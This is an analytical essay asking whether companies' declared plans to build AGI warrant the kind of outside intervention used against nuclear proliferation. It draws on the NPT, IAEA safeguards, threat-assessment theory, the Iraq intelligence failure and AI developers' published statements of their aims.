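# When a Stated Intention to Build Something Dangerous Warrants Intervention: Nuclear Proliferation and AGI

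## The comparison between announcing AGI and announcing a bomb

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Several companies say they are trying to build it, and some of their leaders say it could end in catastrophe. Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons, or the means to make them, to states or groups that lack them. Governments have responded to suspected weapon programmes with inspections, sanctions and air strikes, but they have mostly treated companies trying to build AGI as ordinary technology firms. Whether that difference is justified depends on judgements about the builder, the thing built and the measures available.

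Ozzie Gooen (2021) made the simplest version of this comparison in *Why don't governments seem to mind that companies are explicitly trying to make AGIs?* He posted it on 23 December 2021 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good, and marked it as quickly written and uncertain. He argued that a firm with a sufficient lead in AGI might be able to persuade some people to do almost anything, break into government weapon systems, dominate vital parts of the economy and obstruct rival AGI projects. He would expect a company that claimed to be building "a private nuclear arsenal" to draw attention, but as far as he could tell, companies that claimed to be building AGI drew almost none.

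Gooen had asked the question on Facebook before, and he recorded three replies with his own answers. Some people said that the companies were absurdly overconfident. He answered that many people in his circle gave them a legitimate chance within 10 to 50 years, but conceded that most of the rest of the world did not. Others said that governments were incompetent. He agreed in part, but added that official inattention can change quickly, particularly in the United States. Others expected AGI to arrive gradually and give no single company a dominant advantage. Gooen was unsure about this. He would hesitate to put more than a 70 per cent chance on one or a few companies gaining a serious lead and global power with it, but he also doubted that a company could be sure of building something so general without creating an international security problem.

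### The argument in five premises

The post asks a question, but an argument lies behind it. Anyone who thinks that announcing AGI should bring the kind of response that announcing a bomb would bring has to hold five things:

1. The actor means it. The declaration is a real commitment, and not advertising, bargaining or bluff.
2. The actor could do it, in something like the stated time.
3. The result would be dangerous to people outside the project.
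4. Outsiders can know all this well enough, and early enough, to act on it.
5. Some measure exists that would do more good than harm.

Outsiders have a case for taking that measure if, and only if, all five premises hold. If a government gave each premise an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it would be 59 per cent. The premises are not independent, however (a firm that could plainly succeed has more reason to mean what it says), and a one-in-three chance may be enough to justify acting where the harm is vast and the measure imposes little burden. A government must therefore decide how sure it needs to be, as well as whether each premise is true. The following sections examine the premises in turn and address both questions.

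The replies to Gooen differ in which premise they dispute, if any. People who call the companies overconfident are denying that they could build AGI. People who expect AGI to arrive gradually doubt that it is dangerous, or at least doubt the danger of one firm pulling far ahead. People who say governments are incompetent dispute no premise, since an incompetent government may ignore a sound argument.

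In the comments under the post, Jackson Wagner pointed out that ambitious companies also plan to colonise Mars, replace state currencies and supply almost limitless fusion power, and that governments seem nearly as calm about those plans. To officials, AGI may look like one more grand promise from the technology industry. Another commenter, Taymon, answered that governments do take seriously the parts of such plans that they believe in, such as rocket launches or the use of cryptocurrency to evade tax, and ignore the parts that they expect to fail. On this account, officials are calm because they habitually discount what companies say about themselves, which is sensible unless a promise of this size turns out to be true.

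Haydn Belfield, whom Gooen introduced as someone who works in the field, thought that transformative AI was several decades away and that governments plan badly that far ahead. He expected them to pay more attention as the capability drew near, as they had with nuclear energy and biotechnology. Greg Colbourn replied that one published estimate put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 10 per cent, which ought to be enough reason to prepare. David Manheim objected to treating government as a single actor. He wrote that the US Defense Department may not be seen to interfere with domestic business, and that the FBI and the National Security Agency can only enforce existing laws. He considered such restraint part of what separates a liberal state from a dictatorship. His objection bears on the last premise, because a useful measure may be missing simply because the law does not allow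 it.

When Peter Wildeford asked what it would look like if the US government did mind, Gooen listed signs such as politicians talking about AGI in public, legislation that named it, and agency reports on possible scenarios. Some of this has since happened, so the government is no longer silent about AGI. But a private nuclear arsenal would draw a much stronger response than attention.

### What the nuclear treaty forbids and permits

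The legal baseline for the nuclear side of the comparison is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other party promises not to receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek or receive help in making them. The nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer such weapons or help others get them, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, and it must say what those events are.

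The treaty also affirms an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the grant-making group Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine *Asterisk* that this may include national plants for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, the two routes to bomb material. A state can comply with the treaty and still be, in his words, "a screw's turn from assembling a weapon". This is called nuclear latency, which means being able to make a weapon fairly quickly without having decided to do so.

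The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps states run nuclear technology safely and monitors whether their activities remain peaceful. Its safeguards are inspections and material accounting, and their sole purpose under the treaty is to verify that a state keeps its promise and diverts nothing to weapons. Robichaud explains that under a basic agreement, the state declares which materials and facilities it will submit to inspection, and the agency cannot impose conditions that the state has not accepted. This weakness became clear in the 1990s, when the agency discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a covert weapons programme. The IAEA then drew up an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more data and faster access, but it applies only in the about 140 states that have volunteered for it.

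The treaty does not forbid announcing a bomb project, but a non-nuclear party that announced one would be giving notice that it meant to break its promise not to build a bomb. This is much of the reason other governments would react before seeing any hardware. AI developers have made no such promise, and no treaty forbids AGI. The nuclear treaty also binds states, not firms, so the company in Gooen's example would answer first to its own government. For most leading AI developers, too, the home government is the first outsider able to intervene, and it may also hope to gain from their success.

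An announcement of AGI is also less definite than an announcement of a bomb. An explosion shows that a state has built a nuclear device, and AGI has no equivalent event. Definitions of AGI differ too. Some writers mean human-level cognitive ability in general, and others mean the capacity to do most paid intellectual work, so two governments could hear the same announcement and disagree about what the company had promised to build. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of extinction from AI, described the companies' goal to a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the record on openparliament.ca, he said they are talking about computers that do the kind of thinking that lets people build moon rockets and develop new science, and that would make all cognitive labour economically redundant. He said the companies expect to get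 close to this within a few years, but allowed that it could take ten.

### Threat as capability multiplied by intent

Defence analysts have long combined the question of whether an actor means it with the question of whether the actor could do it. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces their usual formula to a 1958 article by the political scientist J. David Singer, who wrote:

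Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Singer multiplied the two terms, so the perceived threat disappears when either estimate falls to zero. If he had added them, a heavily armed friend would still count as a considerable threat. With both terms on a scale from 0 to 1, a fanatical group with no laboratory (intent 1, capability 0.01) scores 0.01, and so does a well-armed ally (intent 0.01, capability 1). If an observer is confident that capability is 0.8 but can place intent only between 0.1 and 0.9, the threat could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.72, and further study of capability will not narrow that range much. Because both terms are estimates, the formula describes the threat an observer perceives, which may differ greatly from the actual danger.

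Early forecasts of nuclear proliferation were too high because they in effect assumed that any state able to build a bomb would almost certainly intend to. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making the bomb once it was physically able to. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. Robichaud, who collects these forecasts, attributes the outcome chiefly to choice, arguing that the vast majority of states weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against building a bomb. Outside pressure and security guarantees also increased the drawbacks and reduced the benefits, so some of that restraint resulted from intervention.

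Singer's subject was disarmament, and he wanted to lower the capability term by moving weapons into the custody of the United Nations. Greenhough writes that the Cold War threat instead fell to zero because the collapse of the Soviet Union removed the intent. Zero seems too low, because the two sides still had about 57,000 nuclear weapons when the Cold War ended, by Robichaud's count, and weapons can outlast their holders' goodwill. In May 2026 the European Union's representative at the NPT review conference accused Russia of making nuclear threats in its war against Ukraine, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Jervis made the general point in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that minds change and new leaders take over, so a state with no hostile purpose today may acquire one later.

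That thought is the basis for preventive action, meaning action against a danger that may arise later. Pre-emptive action responds to an attack the defender believes is about to happen. Israel acted preventively when it bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, since neither country had a bomb. Intervention against a declared project is nearly always preventive too, because the declaration comes before the dangerous thing exists. "Intervention" here means any outside measure that constrains a project, from a duty to report up to military attack, and milder measures can be justified even where force clearly is not. Acting early also has risks. According to an article from NDU Press (2016), the publisher of the US National Defense University, Kennedy may have run the greatest unnecessary risk in American history if he exaggerated the threat from Soviet weapons in Cuba in 1962.

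Psychologists and historians have shown that threat perception depends heavily on the observer, including mistrust between the parties, ideological distance, a sense of vulnerability, and the leader's personality. *How leaders perceive security dangers* (Oren, 2025) recounts that for decades the mainstream view was that it resulted from a deliberate estimate of someone's capabilities and intentions. Oren adds that leaders are not conscious of every danger all the time. This could also explain the calm that puzzled Gooen. One of his commenters made a similar point, that people can easily picture a private nuclear weapon, whereas superintelligence sounds like dinner-party talk. If so, official inattention is poor evidence that anyone has examined the danger and found it small.

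For adversaries that are not states, *Terrorist Threat Analysis* (2009) adds a third factor, the adversary's authority to engage a given target by a given kind of attack. AI requires a different change. Singer's "intent" is hostile intent, whereas an AI developer who announces AGI professes an intent to build and disclaims any intent to harm. A believable disclaimer would reduce the product to zero if deliberate misuse by the owner were the only danger, but Robichaud notes that AI safety researchers worry just as much about powerful civilian systems that are misaligned, meaning that their aims depart from those of their makers. Good intentions do not remove that risk. In the five premises, then, "the actor means it" has to refer to the intent to build, and a hostile purpose is only one way the result might be dangerous.

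### What an analogy between unlike things can do

Critics often dismiss the nuclear comparison because AI is a general-purpose technology with many civilian uses, whereas a bomb is a narrow class of weapon. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) tested this objection by reviewing 43 works that use a nuclear case or theory to discuss AI governance. She found them by searching scholarly databases, preprints and policy reports.

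The works fall into four areas. Some draw on the early history of nuclear technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed postwar plans for international control. Others borrow from nuclear strategy, such as a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that rival powers might deter one another from seeking AI dominance by being able to sabotage one another's projects. A larger debate concerns international institutions, above all an "IAEA for AI", and the newest group draws on the safety regulation of nuclear power stations. Writers in all four areas justify the comparison by the scale of possible harm and the dual use of both technologies. They also repeatedly note the same differences: software is intangible, AI moves fast, private firms dominate it, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its risk.

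Hatz finds that authors use the analogy in three ways that do not require the two technologies to be alike. On her account, even a policy that worked for uranium but would fail for AI is instructive. First, the analogy provides concepts, such as deterrence and stability, that help to state exactly how the AI case differs from the nuclear one. Second, it provides warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and an AI treaty that froze one country's lead might be rejected for the same reason. Third, it widens the range of proposals that people are willing to discuss, because statesmen once seriously considered handing all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body.

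This is a fair defence, but Hatz's method limits what it can prove. She left out works that did not engage closely with a nuclear case or made no recommendation for AI. A study that concluded the precedent taught nothing would probably have been excluded, so the 43 works show what people have used the analogy for but give little evidence of how often it misleads. Some of the works also caution that nuclear history is a single case. Her four areas concern how to govern a dangerous technology once people have recognised it, and none covers how to judge a particular builder's declaration.

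### Denied intent and declared intent

The main uncertainty seems to be intent in the nuclear case, and capability and danger in the AGI case. Suspected proliferators usually deny that they want a bomb, but inspectors can measure their material and nobody doubts that a bomb would work. India, for example, set off a nuclear device in 1974 and called it peaceful. AI developers openly state their intent, but experts dispute whether they can succeed and how dangerous success would be. If this contrast holds, nuclear agencies' skill in inferring hidden intent from visible equipment would help little with AI developers, and the harder task would be estimating what their systems could do.

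It is only a hypothesis, and the exceptions are easy to find. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto of Pakistan openly said that his people would "eat grass or leaves" if that was what it took to get a bomb. Measurement, meanwhile, depends on access. According to the United Nations, the US delegate at the 2026 review conference said that Iran had enriched uranium to levels with no civilian purpose while refusing the IAEA access and information. Iran's delegate accused its attackers of distorting reality by claiming that Iran had been two weeks from a weapon. The conference ended without agreement, and the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that Iran also objected to the removal of language condemning American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. By then, decades of safeguards had settled neither what Iran intended nor what it possessed.

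AI development can also be partly measured. Training an advanced model takes a great deal of computing power, and Robichaud points out that outsiders can locate and observe the server clusters that provide it. They cannot easily tell whether a cluster is being put to good or bad use. Nuclear inspectors have a related difficulty with an enrichment plant, but they at least know which material to look for and how much of it makes a bomb.

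## How intent is judged in nuclear cases

An enrichment plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. Often a lawful programme differs from an unlawful one only in its purpose, which no instrument can detect. Governments have therefore inferred purpose from conduct and given inspectors the narrower job of checking material and declarations.

### Article II and the Foster criteria

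In Article II of the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. The promise also covers "other nuclear explosive devices", so a party cannot justify building a bomb by saying it is for digging canals. The treaty does not define a nuclear weapon or specify when manufacture begins. A finished bomb plainly counts, but a design, a machined part or a plant that could produce bomb material is harder to classify.

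On 10 July 1968, William Foster, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee how American negotiators had explained the word "manufacture" to other governments. The negotiators thought a comprehensive definition was impossible because nobody could foresee every situation, so they offered a test of purpose. Facts indicating that an activity was meant to produce a nuclear explosive "would tend to show non-compliance". Foster's examples were building an experimental or prototype device and producing components that could have no other use. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* reprints his answer in full in its January 2025 edition.

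Foster also listed activities that the United States would not regard as violations in themselves. A state could enrich uranium and stockpile bomb-usable material for a peaceful programme, develop plutonium-fuelled reactors, and study plutonium metal, provided that it kept all of this under safeguards. Safeguards would help to allay suspicion but would not settle whether the state was complying.

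Both of Foster's examples of non-compliance involve objects with a single use, so making one is evidence of its purpose. An enrichment plant is much weaker evidence, so an observer has to look at the surrounding facts, which presumably include what the government says. Foster did not discuss a state that announces its safeguarded plant is for a bomb, but his wording seems to imply that the announcement would be evidence of a breach, even though the plant would be physically unchanged.

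According to the Congressional Research Service, the treaty has no procedure for deciding whether a party has violated it, and the UN Security Council has no responsibility to adjudicate violations. Governments therefore reach their own conclusions. In 2005 the US State Department cited Foster when it argued that a judgement under Article II must consider all the facts, including the state's purpose. Not all experts agree that apparent intentions can establish a violation.

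### What inspectors report

The IAEA's inspectors check whether a state has declared its nuclear material correctly and completely. *Iran's Nuclear Program* (Kerr, 2009), an earlier edition of the same congressional report, quotes Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, on the limits of that job. In 2005 he said that the agency had no "all-encompassing mandate to look for every computer study on weaponization", and that its task was to ensure that states declared all their nuclear material. In 2006 he told the agency's board that it had limited legal authority to pursue possible weapons work unless there was some link to such material.

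Inspectors have much firmer authority over stocks of reactor fuel than over computer studies of how to detonate a bomb. But such studies are better evidence of purpose, because they have few innocent explanations.

For 2024 the IAEA concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in 75 states. That finding covers material and what states do with it, and leaves open whether a minister wants a bomb now or may want one next year. The agency can also withhold an assurance. It has told Iran that it cannot vouch for an exclusively peaceful programme until Iran helps to resolve the outstanding questions. According to Arab News' *Iran ‘is not and was not’ developing nuclear weapons*, Rafael Grossi, the present director general, said that the agency's reports "reflect technical facts, not political judgments", though governments may read such a statement about their programme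 as an accusation.

The physicist James Acton argues in *The Problem with Nuclear Mind Reading* (2009) that the wider system does not keep to this division of labour, because the IAEA attaches importance to intentions that its investigators do not and cannot assess. Debates about enforcement then become unresolvable arguments about ambiguous activities, which makes decisive action less likely. He wants governments to respond to a state's breaches of its undertakings, whatever its reasons.

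Acton later noticed that American officials and scientists had made much the same point in 1946. *Acheson-Lilienthal Already Said It* (Acton, 2009) quotes *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, their plan for an international authority that would control every dangerous nuclear activity. Under the plan, a state would break the rules just by opening its own uranium mine. The mine itself would be a "red light", so nobody would have to wait for evidence that its owners meant to misuse the ore. The planners also expected the full effort, from mine to bomb, to be too large to hide.

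Governments never created that authority. The NPT took nearly the opposite course, permitting most of the steps towards a bomb and forbidding the last ones. The more a treaty permits, the more depends on a state's purpose, which is one reason Robichaud wrote in Asterisk that nonproliferation "relies so heavily on state intent". Governments may have to judge purpose more often in future. The foreword to Levite and Dalton's *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* predicts that more countries will approach the ability to build a weapon, some of them unintentionally.

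The same choice arises for AI. A government could ban a certain kind of training run outright, or ban it only when it is done for certain purposes. Only the second rule would require officials to judge what a developer intended.

### Signs of a weapon purpose

The State Department's 2005 report listed activities that could indicate a breach of Article II. As the Congressional Research Service summarises them, they are:

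- nuclear facilities that the state has not declared;
- purchases that do not fit a civil programme, especially through front companies or with false papers;
- security beyond what a civil installation would need;
- repeated safeguards violations that look like deliberate deception and not like error;
- a programme that makes little sense for peaceful purposes and a great deal of sense for weapons.

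The first four signs mostly show that a state is hiding something or guarding it closely, and the observer must still work out what it is and why. The last sign is more informative because it comes from comparing the whole programme with the state's stated reason for it.

Dalton, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) developed that comparison into a method in *Toward a Nuclear Firewall*, consulting technical and policy experts and testing the result against historical cases. An analyst first asks whether each activity has a plausible technical or commercial explanation, and then whether the programme as a whole resembles a real nuclear power programme. The analyst also looks for missing activities, which can matter just as much. A country that enriches uranium for its reactors will eventually need a factory to turn the uranium into fuel, so enrichment without fuel fabrication is suspicious. It is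 also suspicious if a country with no power reactors moves from laboratory research to large-scale enrichment, or if a country unloads reactor fuel after an unusually short time, which is a way to obtain plutonium suited to weapons.

Dalton and colleagues also look for work on warheads and missiles, and for military preparations to use a nuclear weapon. An explosive test that substitutes depleted uranium for bomb material would count heavily, even if nobody had found any bomb material. But they concluded that technical measurements alone rarely establish where a programme is heading, so they add contextual evidence such as a state's record of cooperation with the IAEA. They accept a fairly high rate of false alarms because they want the method to prompt questions and early diplomacy, where a false alarm does far less harm than one that leads to war. They did not design it as the sole basis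 for punishment.

American officials have gone further and put part of the burden of proof on the suspected state. A US statement on the treaty, reproduced in *NPT Article IV* on the website New Paradigms Forum, calls on non-nuclear states to be transparent enough "to demonstrate their peaceful intent". A state can do this for a working power station by opening it to inspection, but it is much harder to show that something which once existed is gone.

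### Denials, conditional threats and aspirations

Governments and groups also talk about their nuclear intentions, but they rarely announce them outright. The main exception is North Korea, which declared in 2005 that it had made nuclear weapons. More often, they deny wanting a bomb, threaten to get one if something else happens, or say they want one but have no means of getting it.

On 7 December 2002, Iraq formally denied having weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical or biological weapons) in a declaration of about 12,000 pages to the United Nations. The chief UN inspectors found little new in it. The US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, called it a further breach of Iraq's obligations, and the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

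In a CBS television interview in March 2018, Mohammed bin Salman, the Saudi crown prince, said that his country did not want a nuclear bomb, but that if Iran developed one, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". Saudi Arabia was, and is, a party to the NPT. Some members of the US Congress demanded stricter conditions for any sale of American nuclear technology to the kingdom, but the Trump administration kept negotiating a civil nuclear agreement. No government imposed sanctions over the remark.

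There were good reasons for a mild response. Saudi Arabia had no enrichment plant, and the prince's condition, an Iranian bomb, had not been met. He was also talking to an ally, and his threat gave Washington a reason to keep Iran from getting a bomb whether or not he had a plan to carry it out. An observer could take him seriously and still conclude that the best response was to deal with Iran or strengthen the American security guarantee.

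When *Time* magazine asked Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, about nuclear and chemical weapons in December 1998, he called acquiring weapons for the defence of Muslims a religious duty, and neither confirmed nor denied having any. The United States was already pursuing him for the bombing of two of its embassies that August. It had fired cruise missiles at camps in Afghanistan and a factory in Sudan that it linked to chemical weapons, and its prosecutors had accused him of trying to obtain nuclear components. His remarks added little to the American campaign against him, which his attacks had prompted. Washington already took his hostility for granted, but it became far more alarmed in late 2001, when it learned that he had met retired Pakistani nuclear scientists and raised its estimate of his capability. Pakistan detained the scientists, and the director of the CIA flew to Islamabad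 to press for an investigation.

Iraq, which denied having a programme, therefore met by far the harshest response. Three selected cases cannot establish a rule, and Iraq differed from Saudi Arabia in almost every way that mattered to Washington. But the cases suggest that governments give a statement less weight than the speaker's record, capabilities and relationship with them. If governments judge AI developers similarly, a familiar domestic company could announce an alarming plan and meet little resistance, even from officials who believed it.

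### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

Iraq joined the NPT in its first years and accepted safeguards. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, and over the rest of the decade Iraq built up a secret enrichment programme while IAEA inspectors visited its declared sites. After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to disclose and surrender its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. The IAEA handled the nuclear part, and a new UN commission handled the rest.

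In its first declaration, in April 1991, Iraq did not admit to having a nuclear weapon programme. That June, inspectors saw trucks carrying away large magnets for enriching uranium, and Iraqi guards fired into the air to keep them back. In July Iraq admitted to enriching uranium but still denied having wanted a weapon. In September inspectors in Baghdad seized documents on bomb design, and Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a car park for four days. Western intelligence services had known Iraq was interested in a bomb but had missed most of the programme.

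Over the following years, the inspectors dismantled what they found. By early 1994 they had removed the last of Iraq's known weapon-usable nuclear material, and in 1997 the IAEA saw no indication that Iraq could still produce such material in useful amounts. But in the summer of 1991 Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons without inspectors present and without keeping full records, so much of the proof that they were gone was missing.

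In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Fearing what he would reveal, Iraq handed over many documents. It admitted putting biological agents into weapons and starting a rushed attempt in 1990 to make a bomb from safeguarded reactor fuel. Kamel also told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed all its forbidden weapons. This claim was largely correct, but analysts remembered the new evidence of Iraq's lying much better.

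Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not return for four years. Saddam denied having forbidden weapons and wanted an end to sanctions, yet he restricted inspections and seemed willing to leave others unsure whether he had such weapons. After his capture, he told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran learning of Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react to his refusal to readmit inspectors. A denial that convinced the United States would also have revealed that weakness to Iran. Some of his generals believed that Iraq still had chemical or biological weapons until he told them otherwise shortly before the invasion.

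In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons. Most of them also judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They based this partly on Iraq's purchase of high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for enrichment centrifuges. Centrifuge experts at the Energy Department thought the tubes were for artillery rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau disputed the whole case for a revived nuclear programme.

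Even attempts to comply could look like deceit. In February 2003 Powell played the Security Council an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi officer told another to remove the expression "nerve agents" from wireless instructions, and he presented it as concealment. *Saddam's Delusions* (2006), by Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray, drew on captured Iraqi records they had studied for the US military. It explains the order as part of the government's effort by then to clear out every trace of its old programmes so that inspectors would find nothing to object to. The order would have made sense whether or not Iraq was hiding nerve gas.

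Inspectors returned in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that three months of intrusive inspections had found "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapons programme". He said the tubes were probably for rockets, and that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, had found no stockpiles, but Iraq had not accounted for everything it once possessed, and he asked for more months to resolve the rest. Vice-President Dick Cheney said on television on 16 March that he thought ElBaradei was wrong, and the invasion began four days later.

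After the invasion, the American government sent a large team, the Iraq Survey Group, to search Iraq. The group published its main findings in 2004 under Charles Duelfer. It found that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. It found some old munitions but no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. But Duelfer concluded that Saddam had wanted to recover the capability once sanctions ended, mainly because of Iran, though the team found no written plan.

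Saddam therefore wanted nuclear weapons, and perhaps intended to build them if circumstances allowed, but he had no active programme. Observers who said that he had not given up his ambitions were probably right, but they were wrong to infer that a programme was already under way. "Intent" can mean a hope, a plan that depends on future events, a decision, or work in progress, and evidence for one of these may be poor evidence for the next.

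### Why the wrong inference seemed reasonable

President Bush appointed a commission led by Laurence Silberman, a federal judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, to find out what had gone wrong. It reported in March 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. It blamed the nuclear error mainly on their misreading of the aluminium tubes. More generally, it found that analysts had assumed Iraq had forbidden weapons and had in effect required proof that it did not. The commission found no sign that political pressure had made analysts change their conclusions, but it had no mandate to examine how politicians used the intelligence.

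The political scientist Robert Jervis reviewed this and the other American and British inquiries in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006). He agreed that the agencies had made serious errors, but he thought the inquiries were too quick to infer from the bad result that the reasoning had been bad throughout. In his view, the agencies reached the wrong conclusion largely because it was more plausible than the alternatives. Saddam had run secret programmes before, had used chemical weapons, and had dangerous neighbours. He was also enduring ruinous sanctions that he could apparently have ended by cooperating. Before the war, hardly anyone had a good explanation of why he would do so if he had no weapons to protect. The true explanation, which involved his fear of Iran and misjudgement of the United States, would have sounded far-fetched.

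Jervis criticized the agencies' confidence. They treated scattered reports as independent confirmation, when the reports seemed convincing mainly because they fitted what analysts already believed. They also gave too little thought to the absence of evidence that should have existed. In his later book on the subject, quoted in Shepherd Express, he wrote that what people saw "was strongly influenced by their expectations and needs". He argued that better work would have made the estimate less certain but would not have reversed it.

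Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose two analysts both start out 80 per cent sure that Iraq has an active programme, which is odds of 4 to 1, and then consider its years of obstruction. Both think a government with a programme would have a 90 per cent chance of obstructing inspectors. The first analyst thinks a government without a programme would have only a 10 per cent chance of obstructing them. Obstruction is then nine times as likely with a programme as without, so the odds rise to 36 to 1, or about 97 per cent. The second analyst can imagine other motives for obstruction and puts that chance at 60 per cent. Obstruction is then only 1.5 times as likely with a programme, so the odds rise to 6 to 1, or about 86 per cent, and both analysts still think Iraq probably has a programme.

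The difference matters more when inspectors find nothing. If the second analyst thinks inspectors would miss a real programme 20 per cent of the time, that analyst's estimate falls from 86 per cent to about 55. If the first thinks Iraqi deception would make them miss it 90 per cent of the time, the estimate of 97 per cent hardly changes. An observer who attributes every empty site to skilful concealment will learn almost nothing from inspections, so ElBaradei's report in March 2003 could do little to change that observer's mind.

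A more cautious estimate would probably not have prevented the war. *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, argues that honest mistakes by the agencies cannot be blamed for the decision to invade. It repeats reports that neither President Bush nor his national security adviser read the whole estimate at the time, and that the public campaign for war had begun before the estimate was written. If so, the inquiries better explain why officials could believe the case for war than why the government chose it. The error about Iraq's programme is instructive either way, because many opponents of the invasion made it too.

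Iraq gives Acton's proposal mixed support. In 2003 the inspectors who looked only at sites, equipment and material were right about the nuclear programme, while the analysts who reasoned from Saddam's character and history were wrong. But inspectors in the 1980s had also concentrated on material, and they missed the programme because they saw only what Iraq declared. Judging conduct works better than guessing at motives if inspectors can see enough of the conduct.

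Iraq's denial that it had a nuclear weapons programme was false in April 1991 but true in December 2002. Outsiders could not tell this from the denials alone, because a government would have denied having a programme whether or not it had one. Having lied once, Iraq needed some other way to show that it was now telling the truth. South Africa did so after dismantling its six nuclear weapons. It joined the NPT in 1991, disclosed the former programme in 1993, and opened sites and records to the IAEA. It too had destroyed sensitive weapon documents, but inspectors could compare its surviving production records with its uranium and question the people who had done the work.

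South Africa also had a new political direction and expected to gain from being believed. Saddam had less reason to expect this. A 1998 US law had made removing his government an aim of American policy, so he could doubt that full disclosure would end the pressure on him. If outsiders will not believe a true denial, or will not ease their demands when they do, a government has much less incentive to make the denial true.

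## Whether AI developers mean what they say about AGI

In 2002 Iraq truthfully denied having a nuclear weapons program, and outsiders did not believe it. AI developers openly say they intend to build AGI, and outsiders have to decide whether to believe them. A government that wants a bomb usually has reason to hide it, but a company that claims to be close to AGI may attract investors, engineers and customers. Observers of AI developers therefore have to watch for exaggeration more than for concealment.

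### What the developers have declared

In its Charter, first published in April 2018, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI promises to try to build such systems itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build them safely. Because the company was already worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, it promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help that project instead.

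In *Reflections* (January 2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". He added that it was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence, which is AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he called OpenAI a superintelligence research company "before anything else", and wrote that somebody still had to solve the problem of misaligned AI.

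In October 2025, according to The Information, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that AI would do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, that it had met the first target by its own measurements. It defined an intern as a system that works under human direction and can handle clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take an experienced scientist several days. According to Fortune (2026), the system promised for 2028 would be able to set its own research questions.

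Other developers describe the goal in their own terms. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, notes that several companies have stated an intention to build AGI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, mostly avoids the word. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, instead describes "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, work alone for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies. The essay is mainly a forecast, but it also describes Anthropic using its current models to build the next ones faster. Mark Zuckerberg set out Meta's aim in a July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 as a small laboratory with a single planned product, a safe superintelligence. Google DeepMind published a long paper on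 AGI safety in April 2025 that treated the arrival of such systems by 2030 as plausible. In China, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's main objective in AI, and in September he called it a step on the way to superintelligence.

| Developer | Date | Stated aim | Stated danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2018 | Build AGI, or help others to build it | A race without time for safety |
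| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Build a safe superintelligence and nothing else | Capability getting ahead of safety |
| Google DeepMind | April 2025 | Develop AGI responsibly | Misuse or misalignment that harms humanity as a whole |
| Meta | July 2025 | Give everyone a "personal superintelligence" | "Novel safety concerns" |
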